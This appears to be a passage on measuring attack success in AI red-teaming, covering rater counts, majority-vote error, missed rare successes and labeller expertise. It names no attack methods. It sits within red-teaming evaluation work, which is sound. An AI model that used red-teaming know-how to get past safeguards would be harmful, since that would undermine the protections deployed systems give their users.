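The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports simulations based on five sets of human ratings. Capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten raters per item. When only the majority verdict mattered, rating many items with a few raters each worked better. To estimate a success rate, 1,000 labels would therefore be better used on 333 elites with three raters each than on 100 with ten. For contested categories such as hate speech, the share of raters who see harm may be more informative than the majority verdict, so ten or more raters per elite would be worthwhile.

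Rater errors lower the measured success rate when the true rate is high. If 95% of elites work and each rater is right 90% of the time, a single rater will confirm about 86% of all elites. A majority of three raters with independent errors will confirm about 92%.

A majority vote is less accurate than a single rater when each rater is wrong more often than right. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for blast cells, a type of immature blood cell, in images. When only 10% of the images showed a blast cell, the average person missed more than half of those images, and larger crowds missed more. If each rater independently misses 55%, a majority of three misses 57% and a majority of 11 misses 63%. Raters might overlook real successes in the same way in an archive where few attacks work. Adding responses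 from outside the archive can make the mix of successes and failures more even, as long as the team leaves them out when it calculates precision.

Training labellers helps with carelessness and misunderstood instructions. The hired labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to pass a ten-example quiz before starting. But a quiz can't teach someone to recognise a made-up chemical or code that won't run, and adding raters who lack the relevant knowledge doesn't help either. The human labels in *What Counts as Attack Success?* came from one person, whose knowledge limited which claims could be checked. A team can run code in an isolated environment and pay specialists to read a sample of the technical answers. If it can do neither, its labels show only that the target appeared to comply, and it should describe its success rate that way.
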